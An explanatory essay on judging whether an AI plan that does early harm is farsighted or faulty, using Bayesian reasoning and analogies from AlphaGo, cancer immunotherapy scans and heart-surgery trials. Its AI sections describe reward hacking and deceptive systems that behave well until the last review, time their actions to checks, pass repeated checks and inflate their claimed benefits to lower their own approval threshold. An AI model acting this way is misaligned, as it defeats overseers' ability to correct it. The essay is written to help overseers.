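# How overseers can tell a farsighted AI plan from a malfunction when its first steps do harm

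## What has to be told apart, and why early harm does not settle it

An AI system that can plan many steps ahead will sometimes propose or begin a plan whose first effects are bad. The overseer, meaning the person or body that may approve, stop or correct the plan, then has to decide whether the plan is farsighted or the system has malfunctioned. The plan is farsighted if the harm is needed for a later benefit that outweighs it, and the plan does bring about that benefit. If the system has malfunctioned, it has a wrong aim, a wrong picture of the world or an intention to deceive, and nothing good will follow. Surgeons and finance ministers have long faced the same decision about people's plans. The decision is difficult because early harm, a bad effect that appears before the promised benefit is due, can look the same in both cases.

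The best-known case in AI is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Lee resigned after move 211.

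In Go, it was easy to find out whether AlphaGo's move was a mistake. The rules define winning, so there was no doubt that AlphaGo was pursuing the right goal, and the game ended the same day. If the move had been a mistake, as the commentators thought, the only harm would have been one lost game. Nobody had to decide whether to allow the move before it was played.

Some of AlphaGo's bad-looking moves in the match really were bad. Three days after move 37, in the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a surprising move of Lee's poorly, its estimate of its own winning chances collapsed, and it played a run of bad moves and lost. A spectator who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves were deep would have misread that game. In the fifth game, observers were unsure about an early move, which Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described as something that looked like a mistake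 but could have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won, but Hassabis said afterwards that the program had made a bad mistake early on, so a good final result does not show that every earlier step was sound.

Some of the confusion arose because people who follow Go tend to count points, whereas AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. A move that gives up points for safety therefore looks like a loss to someone counting points.

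### The same first months

Outside games, the measure of success may itself be wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, notes that a high-scoring strategy people cannot understand may be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one scored wrongly because it leads into unfamiliar territory.

An imaginary AI system plans a regional health service that treats 1,000 patients a week. It proposes to close two outlying clinics and move their staff to a single large one. After a month the service treats 900 patients a week, and after two months 800. If the plan is farsighted, the figure might climb back to 950 and reach 1,200 by the end of the year. That path, a fall followed by a rise above the starting level, is a J-curve. Economists use the term for reforms under which output falls before it grows. If the system has malfunctioned,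 the figure might instead fall to 700 and stay there, but an overseer who checks after two months would see 800 in either case.

By this definition, a recovery to 980 is not a J-curve, because it leaves patients worse off than if nobody had changed the clinics. The plan must also cause the benefit, so a rise to 1,200 does not make it farsighted if the rise would have happened anyway, for example because a government grant paid for more doctors in the same year.

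### Wrong aim, wrong picture, deception

"Malfunction" covers three different faults, and they leave different traces.

A system with a wrong aim pursues something other than what the overseer wants. Often the cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training in ways the designers did not want. Suppose the designers of the health-service planner rewarded it for short waiting lists. Closing clinics shortens the list if patients who live far away give up and take their names off. Such a system can still forecast events accurately. It might correctly predict that the list will grow for two months and then shrink by a third. An overseer who only compares forecasts with events will miss the fault, because finding it requires checking what happened to the patients who left the list.

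When the system has a wrong picture of the world, the pattern is nearly the reverse. The system has the same goal as the overseer, to treat more patients, but it assumes that the nurses at the closed clinics will transfer, and half of them resign. It states its reasons honestly, and they may be convincing, especially to an overseer who shares the assumption. A careful reading of the plan might therefore miss the error, but counting the nurses at the new clinic in week six would reveal it.

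Deception is harder to catch by checking a system's reasons or forecasts, because a deceptive system chooses both for their effect on the overseer. It can make only forecasts it knows will come true, or behave well until the last review and do the damage afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues worry about agents that learn to undermine evaluations so that they only seem good.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures from more than 3,100 runs of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a database, into seven categories. One category covers instructions that were unclear or that the agent misread. For example, an agent told to change the permissions on all files except the user's own changed them on every file, which is close to a wrong aim. Another category covers false assumptions. An agent writing database queries assumed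 that every table had a column recording when each entry was created, and kept inventing column names to fit that assumption. A single run can show several of these faults at once.

The researchers also had experts label 40 runs by hand. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61, which is respectable by the usual conventions (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they had the record of the run, while an overseer halfway through a plan does not yet know whether there is a failure to explain. The seven categories also leave out deception, so the figure measures agreement only on faults that nobody was trying to hide.

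### What an observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change the overseer's belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the observation come from the base rate, which is how common farsighted plans are among plans that look like this one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the plan is farsighted, divided by its probability if the plan is a malfunction.

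Suppose that 90 of 100 such plans are farsighted and the other 10 are malfunctions, and that early harm is equally likely under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 after the overseer sees the harm. The overseer should still be 90 percent confident that the plan is farsighted, because the harm, however alarming, is not evidence for either explanation.

Early harm leaves the odds unchanged only if farsighted plans and malfunctions are equally likely to cause it. If 30 percent of farsighted plans did early harm and 90 percent of malfunctions did, the likelihood ratio would be one third, the odds that the plan is farsighted would fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and confidence would drop to 75 percent. However, an overseer can easily count the harm twice. If the tally of 90 in 100 came only from plans that had done early harm, the base rate already accounts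 for it, and the overseer has no reason to lower the odds again.

To learn more, the overseer needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, if farsighted plans pass a check 80 percent of the time and malfunctions pass it 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4 for a pass and one quarter for a failure. The table shows the results for 100 plans under two base rates.

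| Base rate and result | Farsighted plans | Malfunctions | Chance that the plan is farsighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in 100, check passed | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| 90 in 100, check failed | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 10 in 100, check passed | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 10 in 100, check failed | 2 | 72 | 3% |

Under the high base rate, a plan that fails the check is still more than twice as likely to be farsighted as a plan that passes it under the low base rate. So two overseers who start from different base rates can see the same plan pass the same check, reason correctly, and reach opposite conclusions.

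Anyone could estimate the base rate for AlphaGo by letting the program play more games. There may be no such count for a new AI system with an unusual plan, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to include all the plans this system has made, all plans to merge clinics, or only those that began badly. Much of the disagreement about whether to trust such plans is probably about the base rate, even when people seem to be arguing about the plan itself.

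Passing a second check can lower confidence in a plan if the malfunctions that passed the first would pass every time. If each check instead gave every malfunction a fresh 80 percent chance of being caught, then from a base rate of 10 in 100, a second pass would raise the probability that a plan is farsighted from 31 to 64 percent, and a third to 88 percent. But the 80 percent figure is an average over different faults. With the base rate of 90 in 100, two malfunctions passed the first check. If both are deceptive systems that would pass any check of this sort, a second round fails about 14 of the 72 farsighted plans and neither of the malfunctions. Confidence in a plan that has passed twice is then 96.6 percent, slightly below the 97.3 percent it had after passing once. If the checks had been independent, it would have been 99.3 percent.

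Repeated reviews can also miss a wrong aim. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that the signals developers use to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If the health-service planner learned from waiting lists, a review that inspects the waiting list will pass it every time.

### When to continue

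A probability is not yet a decision. Let B be the gain from continuing a plan that is in fact farsighted, compared with stopping now, and L the further loss from continuing one that is a malfunction. If p is the probability that the plan is farsighted, continuing is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

p > L / (B + L)

or, put as odds, when the odds that the plan is farsighted exceed L divided by B. The harm already done does not appear in the formula. It may be evidence about p, but it is gone whichever way the overseer decides, and it should neither frighten anyone into stopping nor commit anyone to seeing the thing through.

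When B and L are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Under the high base rate, the probability after a failed check is still 69 percent, so the overseer should continue whatever the result. When L is four times B, the threshold is 80 percent, and the overseer should continue if the plan passes the check and stop it if it fails. When L is fifty times B, the threshold is above 98 percent, and the overseer should stop the plan even if it passes. In this example, the check can change the decision only if L is between about 2 and 36 times B.

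Irreversible harm raises the threshold by raising L, the loss if the step is a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a database agent that deleted the backup before it had finished moving the data, making recovery impossible. In an example with invented numbers, completing such a move is worth 10. While the backup exists, a botched move loses 5 in repeated work, so the threshold is 5/15, or 33 percent. Once the backup is gone, a botched move destroys data worth 990, so the threshold for deleting the backup is 990/1,000, or 99 percent. The system is as reliable as before, but nobody can repair its mistakes after the deletion, so a level of confidence that was ample for copying files is far too low for deleting the backup. As L grows, the threshold approaches certainty, which no check with an ordinary error rate can provide.

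Stopping can be irreversible as well, which overseers can miss if they think of it as the safe default. If the health service has sold the buildings of its old clinics, halting the plan in the second month does not return it to 1,000 patients a week and may leave it at 800. That raises B, the advantage of finishing a good plan over abandoning it, and so lowers the threshold.

A weakness of the rule is that somebody has to supply B, the benefit, and the obvious source is the plan. With L at 9, a promised benefit of 1 sets the threshold at 90 percent, while a promised benefit of 10 lowers it to 47 percent. An overseer who accepts the system's own estimate therefore lets the system set its own threshold. This is tolerable if the only worry is an honest mistake about staffing, but it does not protect against deception.

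### How long systems run between reviews

L also depends on how much a system can do before anyone checks. For most current work, the time between checks is short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code, its programming agent, from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though Anthropic used its own model to classify them and could not see what happened downstream.

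Those measurements date from the start of the year, and people have since handed over larger pieces of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than a tenth of users run three or more agents at once at some point in the week. Inside OpenAI, agents finished 46 percent of research tasks worth two to four human hours without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. These hours also measure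 how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs unattended.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed, which works if they can recognise trouble when it appears. They may not be able to in a J-curve, where harm precedes benefit. If the benefit is due next year, and a farsighted plan and a malfunction would cause the same harm until then, an overseer can check every 45 seconds and learn very little.

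OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still make the larger decisions about whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Three proposals aim to help whoever makes those decisions.

Under the first, the overseer asks for intermediate predictions, which are forecasts of what will be observed before the final outcome is known, and compares them with events as they happen. Chen and colleagues observe a similar shift across research on AI agents, where researchers are replacing a single verdict at the end with step-by-step signals because the verdict becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

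Staged commitment means approving one step at a time, with a review and a chance to stop before the next. This limits L to the damage a single step can do.

The remaining proposal is to require the AI to justify its plan with reasons the overseer can examine. This helps only to the extent that a malfunctioning system is less able than a farsighted one to produce convincing reasons.

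## Tumours that grow on scans before they shrink

Cancer doctors already have a written rule for early harm that may or may not be a bad sign. In some patients who start immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against a cancer, tumours look larger on the first scan and then shrink without any change of treatment. Doctors call this pseudoprogression. On the first scan it looks like true progression, in which the cancer grows because the drug is not working.

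Most of the evidence comes from checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that block the proteins holding back the immune system's T cells. When these drugs work, T cells and other immune cells can enter the tumour and make it swell. Measuring the tumour's width on a scan doesn't show whether immune cells or cancer cells made it grow. *Pitfalls in the radiological response assessment of immunotherapy* (Beer, Hochmair and Prosch, 2018) describes a 54-year-old man with lung cancer whose tumour had grown five weeks into treatment. His doctors continued the drug, and six weeks later the tumour had shrunk.

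The tumour may also look larger because of inflammation inside it, or because the cancer really does grow in the weeks before the immune response starts (Dean, 2026, *CAR T-cell therapy induced pseudoprogression*). The swelling can itself do harm. In CAR T-cell therapy, which uses engineered T cells to attack the cancer, a swollen tumour sometimes presses on vital organs. In one study that Dean reviews, eight patients, a tenth of the total, had pseudoprogression within ten days of treatment, and six of them suffered complications.

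### From RECIST 1.1 to iRECIST

The standard criteria for judging whether a cancer drug is working, called RECIST 1.1, date from 2009. Before treatment, a radiologist chooses up to five tumours, no more than two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. The cancer counts as having progressed if the total later rises by at least 20 percent and at least 5 mm above its lowest value so far. A new tumour also counts as progression, and so does unmistakable growth in the tumours the radiologist follows without measuring. One such scan is normally enough. Later shrinkage does not change the classification, and by then the patient may already have come off the drug.

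In 2017 the group responsible for RECIST published *iRECIST*, a version for immunotherapy trials (Seymour, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2017). *iRECIST* kept the thresholds but changed what follows when a patient crosses them. Suppose a patient's tumours add up to 100 mm before treatment and 125 mm at the first scan. Under iRECIST this is "unconfirmed" progression, and the doctor checks whether the patient is clinically stable. A stable patient is no less fit than before, has no marked increase in symptoms such as pain or breathlessness from the cancer, and needs no extra painkillers, radiotherapy or other palliative care. Only stable patients may stay on the drug, after discussing the scan with their doctor, and they have a second scan four to eight weeks later.

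The table shows what could follow for this patient, assuming that no new tumours appear and the unmeasured ones do not grow.

| Total at second scan | Result under iRECIST |
|---|---|
| 132 mm | Progression confirmed, because the total has risen by at least another 5 mm |
| 127 mm | Still unconfirmed |
| 90 mm | Reset to stable disease |
| 65 mm | Reset to partial response, because the total is at least 30 percent below the starting value |

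After a reset, the first finding of progression no longer counts. The tumours would have to grow past the threshold again, measured from their new lowest total, and a further scan would have to confirm it. If the second scan instead shows no real change, the patient returns to the normal schedule of scans every 6 to 12 weeks, and the progression can remain unconfirmed for several scans in a row.

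When the second scan confirms progression, iRECIST dates it from the first scan. A company testing a drug therefore does not improve its results by having patients with growing tumours wait for a second scan.

Seymour and colleagues wrote iRECIST to standardise trial data, not to guide ordinary treatment. They advised large trials to keep RECIST 1.1 for their main results, because nobody had yet validated the new rule against patients' survival. Six years later, it still had not been validated. In *Towards evidence-based response criteria for cancer immunotherapy*, Garralda, Laurie and colleagues (2023) identify data sharing as the main obstacle, since validation needs patient records from many companies and universities. By then, most immunotherapy trials already let patients continue treatment after a first progression.

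### How often the growth is a false alarm

*Comparison of RECIST 1.1 and iRECIST* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 11 studies with 6,210 patients, all assessed under both rules. In 3.9 percent of patients (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.1), growth that counted as progression under RECIST 1.1 later reversed. Tumours responded to treatment in 23.6 percent of patients under RECIST 1.1 and 24.7 percent under iRECIST, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average time before progression was about two weeks (0.46 months) longer under iRECIST.

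Park and colleagues applied two rules to the same patients, and iRECIST recorded a later progression date for the few whose growth reversed, so the two-week gain does not mean that anybody lived longer. The average gain is small because the choice of rule makes no difference for most patients. If the whole gain belonged to the 3.9 percent, it would be about a year each, but this figure is rough because the two averages do not come from exactly the same studies.

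The 3.9 percent is a share of all patients, including those whose tumours never grew, so it understates the chance that a doctor who sees growth on a scan is seeing a false alarm. If 60 of every 100 patients show growth at some point, the roughly 4 false alarms are all among those 60, or about 1 in 15. The odds are then about 14 to 1 that the growth is real.

A direct count gives a higher figure. *Real-world response assessment of immune checkpoint inhibition* followed 252 people with melanoma or lung cancer, of whom 143 (57 percent) showed progression under RECIST 1.1. Of those 143, 31 (more than 1 in 5) were later classed as having stable disease or a partial response while still on treatment. Only 16 of the 31 had a partial response, about 1 in 9 of those with progression. The other 15 had stable disease, and a slow-growing cancer can sometimes look stable without help from the drug.

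Part of the gap probably comes from patients who stopped treatment. If a patient comes off the drug after the first bad scan, nobody can find out whether the growth would have reversed. One of the 11 studies in the meta-analysis combined 14 drug trials, and almost 80 percent of its patients with unconfirmed progression had no later assessment. Some of these cases may have been unrecorded false alarms, so the figure of 1 in 15 could be too low.

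The type of cancer also matters. *iRECIST*, a guide for radiologists (Persigehl, Lennartz and Schwartz, 2020), reports that about 13 percent of melanoma patients whose cancer progressed on the drug ipilimumab later responded. In the most common form of lung cancer, between 0 and 3.2 percent of progressions on checkpoint inhibitors were followed by a response. The same growth on a scan is therefore much more likely to be a false alarm in the melanoma patients than in the lung cancer patients. For cancers that have spread to the brain, *Incidence and Clinical Features of Pseudoprogression in Brain Metastases* started counting when a tumour began to look suspicious, so its figure of at least 9.4 percent of tumours needs no conversion.

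### What waiting costs

If the odds are 14 to 1 against the drug working, the decision rule favours continuing only when the benefit of keeping an effective drug is more than 14 times the loss from staying on a useless one until the next scan. The benefit can be that large. If stopping an effective drug would shorten a patient's life by two years, waiting would be worthwhile as long as a futile wait would shorten it by less than about seven weeks.

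A patient who stays on a drug that is doing nothing may suffer its side effects and start the next treatment later, perhaps too late to tolerate it. Seymour and colleagues set the eight-week limit so that patients would still be well enough for that next treatment. They would allow a longer wait where pseudoprogression is well documented and no effective alternative exists, because the patient then has less to lose by waiting.

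*Clinical and Biological Factors Associated with Pseudoprogression Under Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* (Toulet, Seegers and colleagues, 2026) reports on 123 patients at a French cancer centre whose scans showed progression but whose doctors suspected a false alarm, or pseudoprogression, and continued treatment. The doctors were right about 56 patients and wrong about 67. If 1 in 15 of all the centre's patients with growing tumours had pseudoprogression, the odds of it were about twelve times higher among the patients the doctors selected. The true difference may be smaller, because the centre did not count all its immunotherapy patients and the study left out anyone who died before the next scan.

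By the follow-up scan, 11 of the 67 patients with true progression had become so ill that they spent most of the day in bed or a chair, compared with none of the 56 with pseudoprogression. The median wait for that scan was 66 days, ten days longer than iRECIST allows. Some of the 11 would no doubt have declined on any treatment, but they had lost two months in which to try one.

The worst case for a doctor who waits is hyperprogression, in which the tumour grows faster after immunotherapy starts than it did before. A common definition requires the growth rate to at least double. *Hyperprogression after Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* (Bruyat, Girard and colleagues, 2026) cites early estimates of 9 percent of patients in one group of trials and 29 percent in another, which used a different definition. According to *Therapeutic Strategies After Immunotherapy Failure in Advanced Non-Small Cell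 Lung Cancer*, the published range is now about 6 to 43 percent. Faster growth after treatment does not prove that the drug caused it, since untreated cancers can also accelerate.

Bruyat and colleagues searched the records of 13,250 patients at four French centres and found 57 whose doctors had noted hyperprogression and who met the definition. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only cases that doctors recorded. The median time from the first dose to hyperprogression was 31 days, and median survival was four months. A routine first scan at six to 12 weeks would often come too late, so the researchers suggest scanning high-risk patients after four to six weeks.

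The iRECIST check on clinical stability would have stopped treatment in all 57 patients, because Bruyat and colleagues included only those with both clinical deterioration and rapid tumour growth. They excluded only two patients whose tumours had accelerated without clinical deterioration. The low number suggests that a patient's condition is a useful warning sign when the scan is ambiguous, although doctors may be less likely to write "hyperprogression" about someone who feels well.

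### Telling the two apart sooner

A doctor who could recognise pseudoprogression at the first scan would not have to wait. The size of the growth is one possible clue. *Optimizing the clinical assessment of pseudoprogression in patients with solid tumors* (Fountoukidis, Tina and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies of confirmed cases. The growth appeared after about two and a half months and averaged 33 percent, and the tumours more than doubled in only 3.9 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that growth above 100 percent strongly suggests true progression.

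The conclusion may be right, but these data cannot establish it. The study included only patients with pseudoprogression, with no comparison group of patients whose cancer was really growing. If true progression also rarely doubled a tumour by the first scan, doubling would be weak evidence of true progression. Doctors are also more likely to stop treatment when a tumour has doubled, and patients who stop cannot be confirmed as having pseudoprogression. New tumours appeared in 35 percent of the confirmed cases, so their appearance does not rule out pseudoprogression.

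A routine blood test helps a little. Toulet and colleagues found that levels of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase were higher on average in patients with true progression. If one patient were picked at random from each group, the one with true progression would have the higher level about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The most promising test measures tumour DNA in the blood. Cancers shed fragments of DNA that last only about half an hour in the bloodstream, so the amount closely tracks changes in the tumour. Immune cells that swell the tumour do not add to it. Zheng, Chi and Guo (2026), in *Circulating tumor DNA molecular response as a complementary biomarker to RECIST*, review a study from the Vall d'Hebron Institute of Oncology in Barcelona that included 45 patients who stayed on immunotherapy after unconfirmed progression. One year later, 80 percent of those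 whose tumour DNA had been falling were alive, compared with 39 percent of those in whom it had been rising. In a second group of patients, the figures were 67 and 16 percent.

The difference is large, but more than a third of the patients with rising DNA in the first group survived the year, so the test does not settle an individual case. It also does not show that continuing the drug helped the others. Some tumours shed too little DNA to measure. Britt (2025) notes in *ctDNA Assay Offers Prognostic Insights for Immunotherapy-Treated Solid Tumors* that the Barcelona test also needs a tumour sample and takes longer than simpler tests. The extra time matters when the deadline is eight weeks.

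Zheng and colleagues also describe BR.36, a trial in 50 people with lung cancer. After about six weeks, tumour DNA had disappeared from the blood of 82 percent of patients who responded on scans and 25 percent of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. The trial did not test whether this ratio holds for patients whose tumours had grown. If it does, the disappearance of the DNA would raise the chance that the growth is a false alarm from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 5, so the doctor would still need the second scan. Rising DNA may be more decisive. In *Clinical validation of a tissue-agnostic genome-wide methylome enrichment assay*, which tested a different blood assay, no patient whose tumour DNA had risen by the third cycle of treatment went on to respond.

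Scans and tumour DNA are both surrogates, which are early measurements used in place of a final outcome that takes too long to observe. Here that outcome is survival. A Danish trial called PRELUCA is testing the separate question of whether patients live longer when doctors act on the DNA. It randomly assigns lung cancer patients to DNA-guided or standard monitoring, and has not yet reported survival.

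PET scans show how much sugar tissue takes up, but they cannot always separate living cancer from swelling, because active immune cells also use a lot of sugar. In the 54-year-old man that Beer and colleagues describe, sugar uptake rose and fell with the size of the tumour, so a PET scan at five weeks would have given the same false alarm. Mladin, Oancea and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of 18F-FDG PET/CT in Monitoring Immunotherapy Response*, consider PET scans promising for lung cancer, but most of the studies they found were small and looked back at old records. A biopsy can show which cells are in the tumour, but surgeons cannot safely reach every tumour.

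### Why the rule is workable

Doctors have no reliable test at the first scan, so they still depend on the second. They can predict that pseudoprogression will usually have stopped by then, and waiting commits them to only a few more weeks of treatment. But Beer and colleagues point out that pseudoprogression can continue for 12 weeks, so a scan at four or even eight weeks will sometimes seem to confirm progression in a tumour that is about to shrink. A longer deadline would help some of these patients but harm the larger number whose cancer is really growing.

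Doctors can justify this allowance for immunotherapy because they know how an effective drug could make a tumour swell. Seymour and colleagues expect the extra scan to make almost no difference for other kinds of treatment. The deadline is short enough to leave most patients fit for another therapy, and doctors stop waiting sooner if the patient's health declines. They can also start from a base rate drawn from thousands of earlier cases, even if they have to convert it.

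Doctors also have an easier task because the date of a scan doesn't affect whether a tumour grows, whereas a deceptive AI system could time its behaviour to its reviews.

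## Heart surgery that costs lives early and saves more later

A cancer patient whose tumour grows on a scan may only seem to be getting worse, and a second scan usually shows within weeks whether they are. Surgery on a failing heart does real harm early, because it kills some patients who would have survived the month without it. Researchers needed ten years to show that the operation saves more lives than it takes.

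In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, often because narrowed coronary arteries supply too little blood to its muscle. In bypass surgery, a surgeon uses vessels from the patient's chest or leg to route blood around the narrowings. Between 2002 and 2007, researchers enrolled 1,212 patients in a trial called STICH. Each patient's heart pushed out at most 35 percent of the blood in its main pumping chamber with each beat, while a healthy heart pushes out more than half. The researchers randomly assigned 610 patients to surgery plus drugs and 602 to drugs alone.

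*Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reported deaths after 30 days and after a median of 56 months. *Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* (2016), by the same team, extended the follow-up to a median of 9.8 years. The hazard ratio in the table is the death rate with surgery divided by the death rate without it, so a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with surgery.

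| Follow-up | Deaths with surgery | Deaths on drugs alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 (3.6%) | 7 (1.2%) | 3.12 (1.33 to 7.31) |
| 56 months | 218 (36%) | 244 (41%) | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.04) |
| 9.8 years | 359 (58.9%) | 398 (66.1%) | 0.84 (0.73 to 0.97) |

For every 100 patients, surgery led to about two more deaths in the first month and seven fewer by the end of follow-up. Total deaths stayed higher in the surgical group for more than two years before the survival curves, which show the share of each group still alive, crossed. Median survival was 7.73 years with surgery and 6.29 years without.

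Cardiologists often quote a higher early death rate, 5.1 percent. *Influence of baseline characteristics, operative conduct, and postoperative course on 30-day outcomes*, by Wrobel, Stevens and colleagues, reports this rate, based on 74 deaths among 1,460 patients. These were all the patients who had surgery in STICH and in a companion trial, where some also had the heart chamber reshaped. The 3.6 percent in the table covers everyone assigned to surgery in the main comparison, including 55 who never had it.

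### Why 30 days and five years were both too soon

A reviewer who looked only at the first 30 days would have concluded, correctly, that surgery tripled the risk of death in that period. It would have been a mistake to judge the whole plan by that result, because the researchers would have expected early deaths whether or not the operation saved lives later. In Bayesian terms, the early deaths had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they were little evidence for or against the plan.

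The early death rate could still have been informative. The researchers accepted only surgeons who had operated on at least 25 similar patients and lost no more than 5 percent of them. That record was, in effect, an intermediate prediction of the early death rate, and the 5.1 percent that Wrobel and colleagues counted was very close. If 15 percent had died, the researchers would have had reason to suspect a problem beyond the known risk of surgery.

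After five years the benefit of surgery was already visible, but there was too little evidence to be sure of it. By then 36 percent of patients had died with surgery and 41 percent without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight, so the result was not significant by the usual standard, and a hasty reader could take that to mean that surgery made no difference. The hazard ratio hardly changed afterwards, moving from 0.86 to 0.84, but the number of deaths rose from 462 to 757, which narrowed the range of plausible values until it excluded 1, the value that would mean no difference.

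The trial could easily have ended sooner. The researchers first planned to follow 2,000 patients for about three years on average and to look for a 25 percent reduction in deaths. Enrolment was slow, so they changed the plan to about 1,200 patients and five years. Under the original plan, they would have counted the deaths when the average patient was only about a year past the point where the curves crossed.

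Some patients also switched treatment. By 56 months, 17 percent of the drug group had had bypass surgery, most often because their symptoms got worse, which made the two groups more alike. When Velazquez and colleagues compared only patients who had kept to their assigned treatment in the first year, the hazard ratio fell to 0.76. That figure is less trustworthy than 0.86 because patients and doctors chose who would switch, and their choice may have depended on how ill the patient was.

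The researchers decided to add five years of follow-up before they knew the 56-month result. If they had decided afterwards, a sceptic could have said that they extended the study until it gave the result they wanted. An overseer faces the same problem when a plan has missed its target and its supporters ask for more time. The request is much more credible if the longer deadline was in the plan from the start.

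### How a monitoring committee avoids stopping too soon

An independent committee reviewed the STICH data ten times while the trial was running. Frequent reviews protect patients, but each one makes it more likely that an alarming or encouraging difference will appear by chance. The committee therefore used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, which require overwhelming evidence at the first reviews and progressively less at later ones. With ten evenly spaced reviews, the difference at the first must be so large that it would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion trials, while at the last it need only be large enough to occur by chance in about one trial in 27.

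Chance alone would produce a difference this large in deaths at 30 days about once in 170 trials. That would impress most readers of a finished study, but it falls far short of the boundary for a first review. The committee never saw the 30-day result in isolation, because patients joined over nearly five years, so at any review some had just had surgery while others were years past it.

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries reduce the risk of stopping a trial early because of a chance result. They weren't designed for survival curves that cross, and they help with such curves only because they make early stopping difficult. In STICH the boundaries were symmetric, so stopping for harm took as much evidence as stopping for benefit. If the operation had been useless, the same boundaries would have prolonged the trial. A committee that expects early deaths therefore also has to use judgement, for example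 by asking whether more patients have died than the surgeons' records predict.

### Counting time instead of deaths

When a treatment does harm first and good later, a single hazard ratio combines the two periods, so the result depends on how long researchers follow the patients. Velazquez and colleagues checked their ten-year result with methods that do not assume a constant hazard ratio and found similar statistical significance. Another approach is restricted mean survival time, the average time patients live within a fixed period, such as the first ten years. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the end of that period.

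In an invented example, 4 of 100 patients who have surgery die at once and 5 more die each year. Of 100 who take only drugs, 7 die each year.

| Years | Deaths with surgery | Deaths on drugs alone | Average time gained by surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | −11 days |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | −15 days |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | 35 | 18 days |
| 10 | 54 | 70 | 7 months |

The survival curves cross after two years, but at that point the surgery group is further behind in average time lived than it was after one year. The patients who died at once have lost two years each, while deaths in the drug group were spread over the period. The surgery group's average doesn't catch up until the fourth year, and most of the benefit comes after the fifth. An overseer who sees a J-curve return to its starting level should remember that the plan still has to make up for the time spent below it.

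Marquis-Gravel, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Risk and Long-Term Mortality With PCI and CABG*, applied the method to STICH. Among the third of patients at lowest surgical risk, restricted mean survival time was longer with the operation. The hazard ratios in the three groups did not differ by more than chance could explain, so the other patients may also have benefited.

The researchers still have to choose the period, and the right choice varies by patient. Eric Velazquez, who led the STICH reports, told Patient Care Online that drugs alone may be better for someone who is unlikely to live two years or does not want to risk surgery. A patient with so little time left would face the early harm and probably not live long enough to benefit.

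### A good plan with a doubtful justification

Surgeons had a clear explanation of why the operation should work. When heart muscle is short of blood for a long time, it can reduce its activity and survive without contracting properly, a state called hibernation. Restoring blood flow should revive hibernating muscle but cannot revive scar tissue. A test for living, or viable, muscle should therefore identify the patients who would benefit from surgery.

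*Myocardial Viability and Survival in Ischemic Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Bonow, Maurer and colleagues, 2011) checked this prediction in 601 of the STICH patients. One test measured how well heart cells took up a radioactive tracer, and the other used ultrasound to see whether a stimulant drug made weak muscle contract. The table shows deaths at five years.

| Test result | Patients | Deaths with surgery | Deaths on drugs alone |
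|---|---|---|---|
| Enough viable muscle | 487 | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Too little viable muscle | 114 | 41.5% | 55.8% |

Patients with viable muscle were more likely to survive, but they did not gain more from surgery. If anything, the gap in outcomes between the treatments was wider in patients without viable muscle, whom the theory would have excluded. Velazquez said in an interview, CardioExchange's *STICH* (2011), that the data hinted these patients may benefit most.

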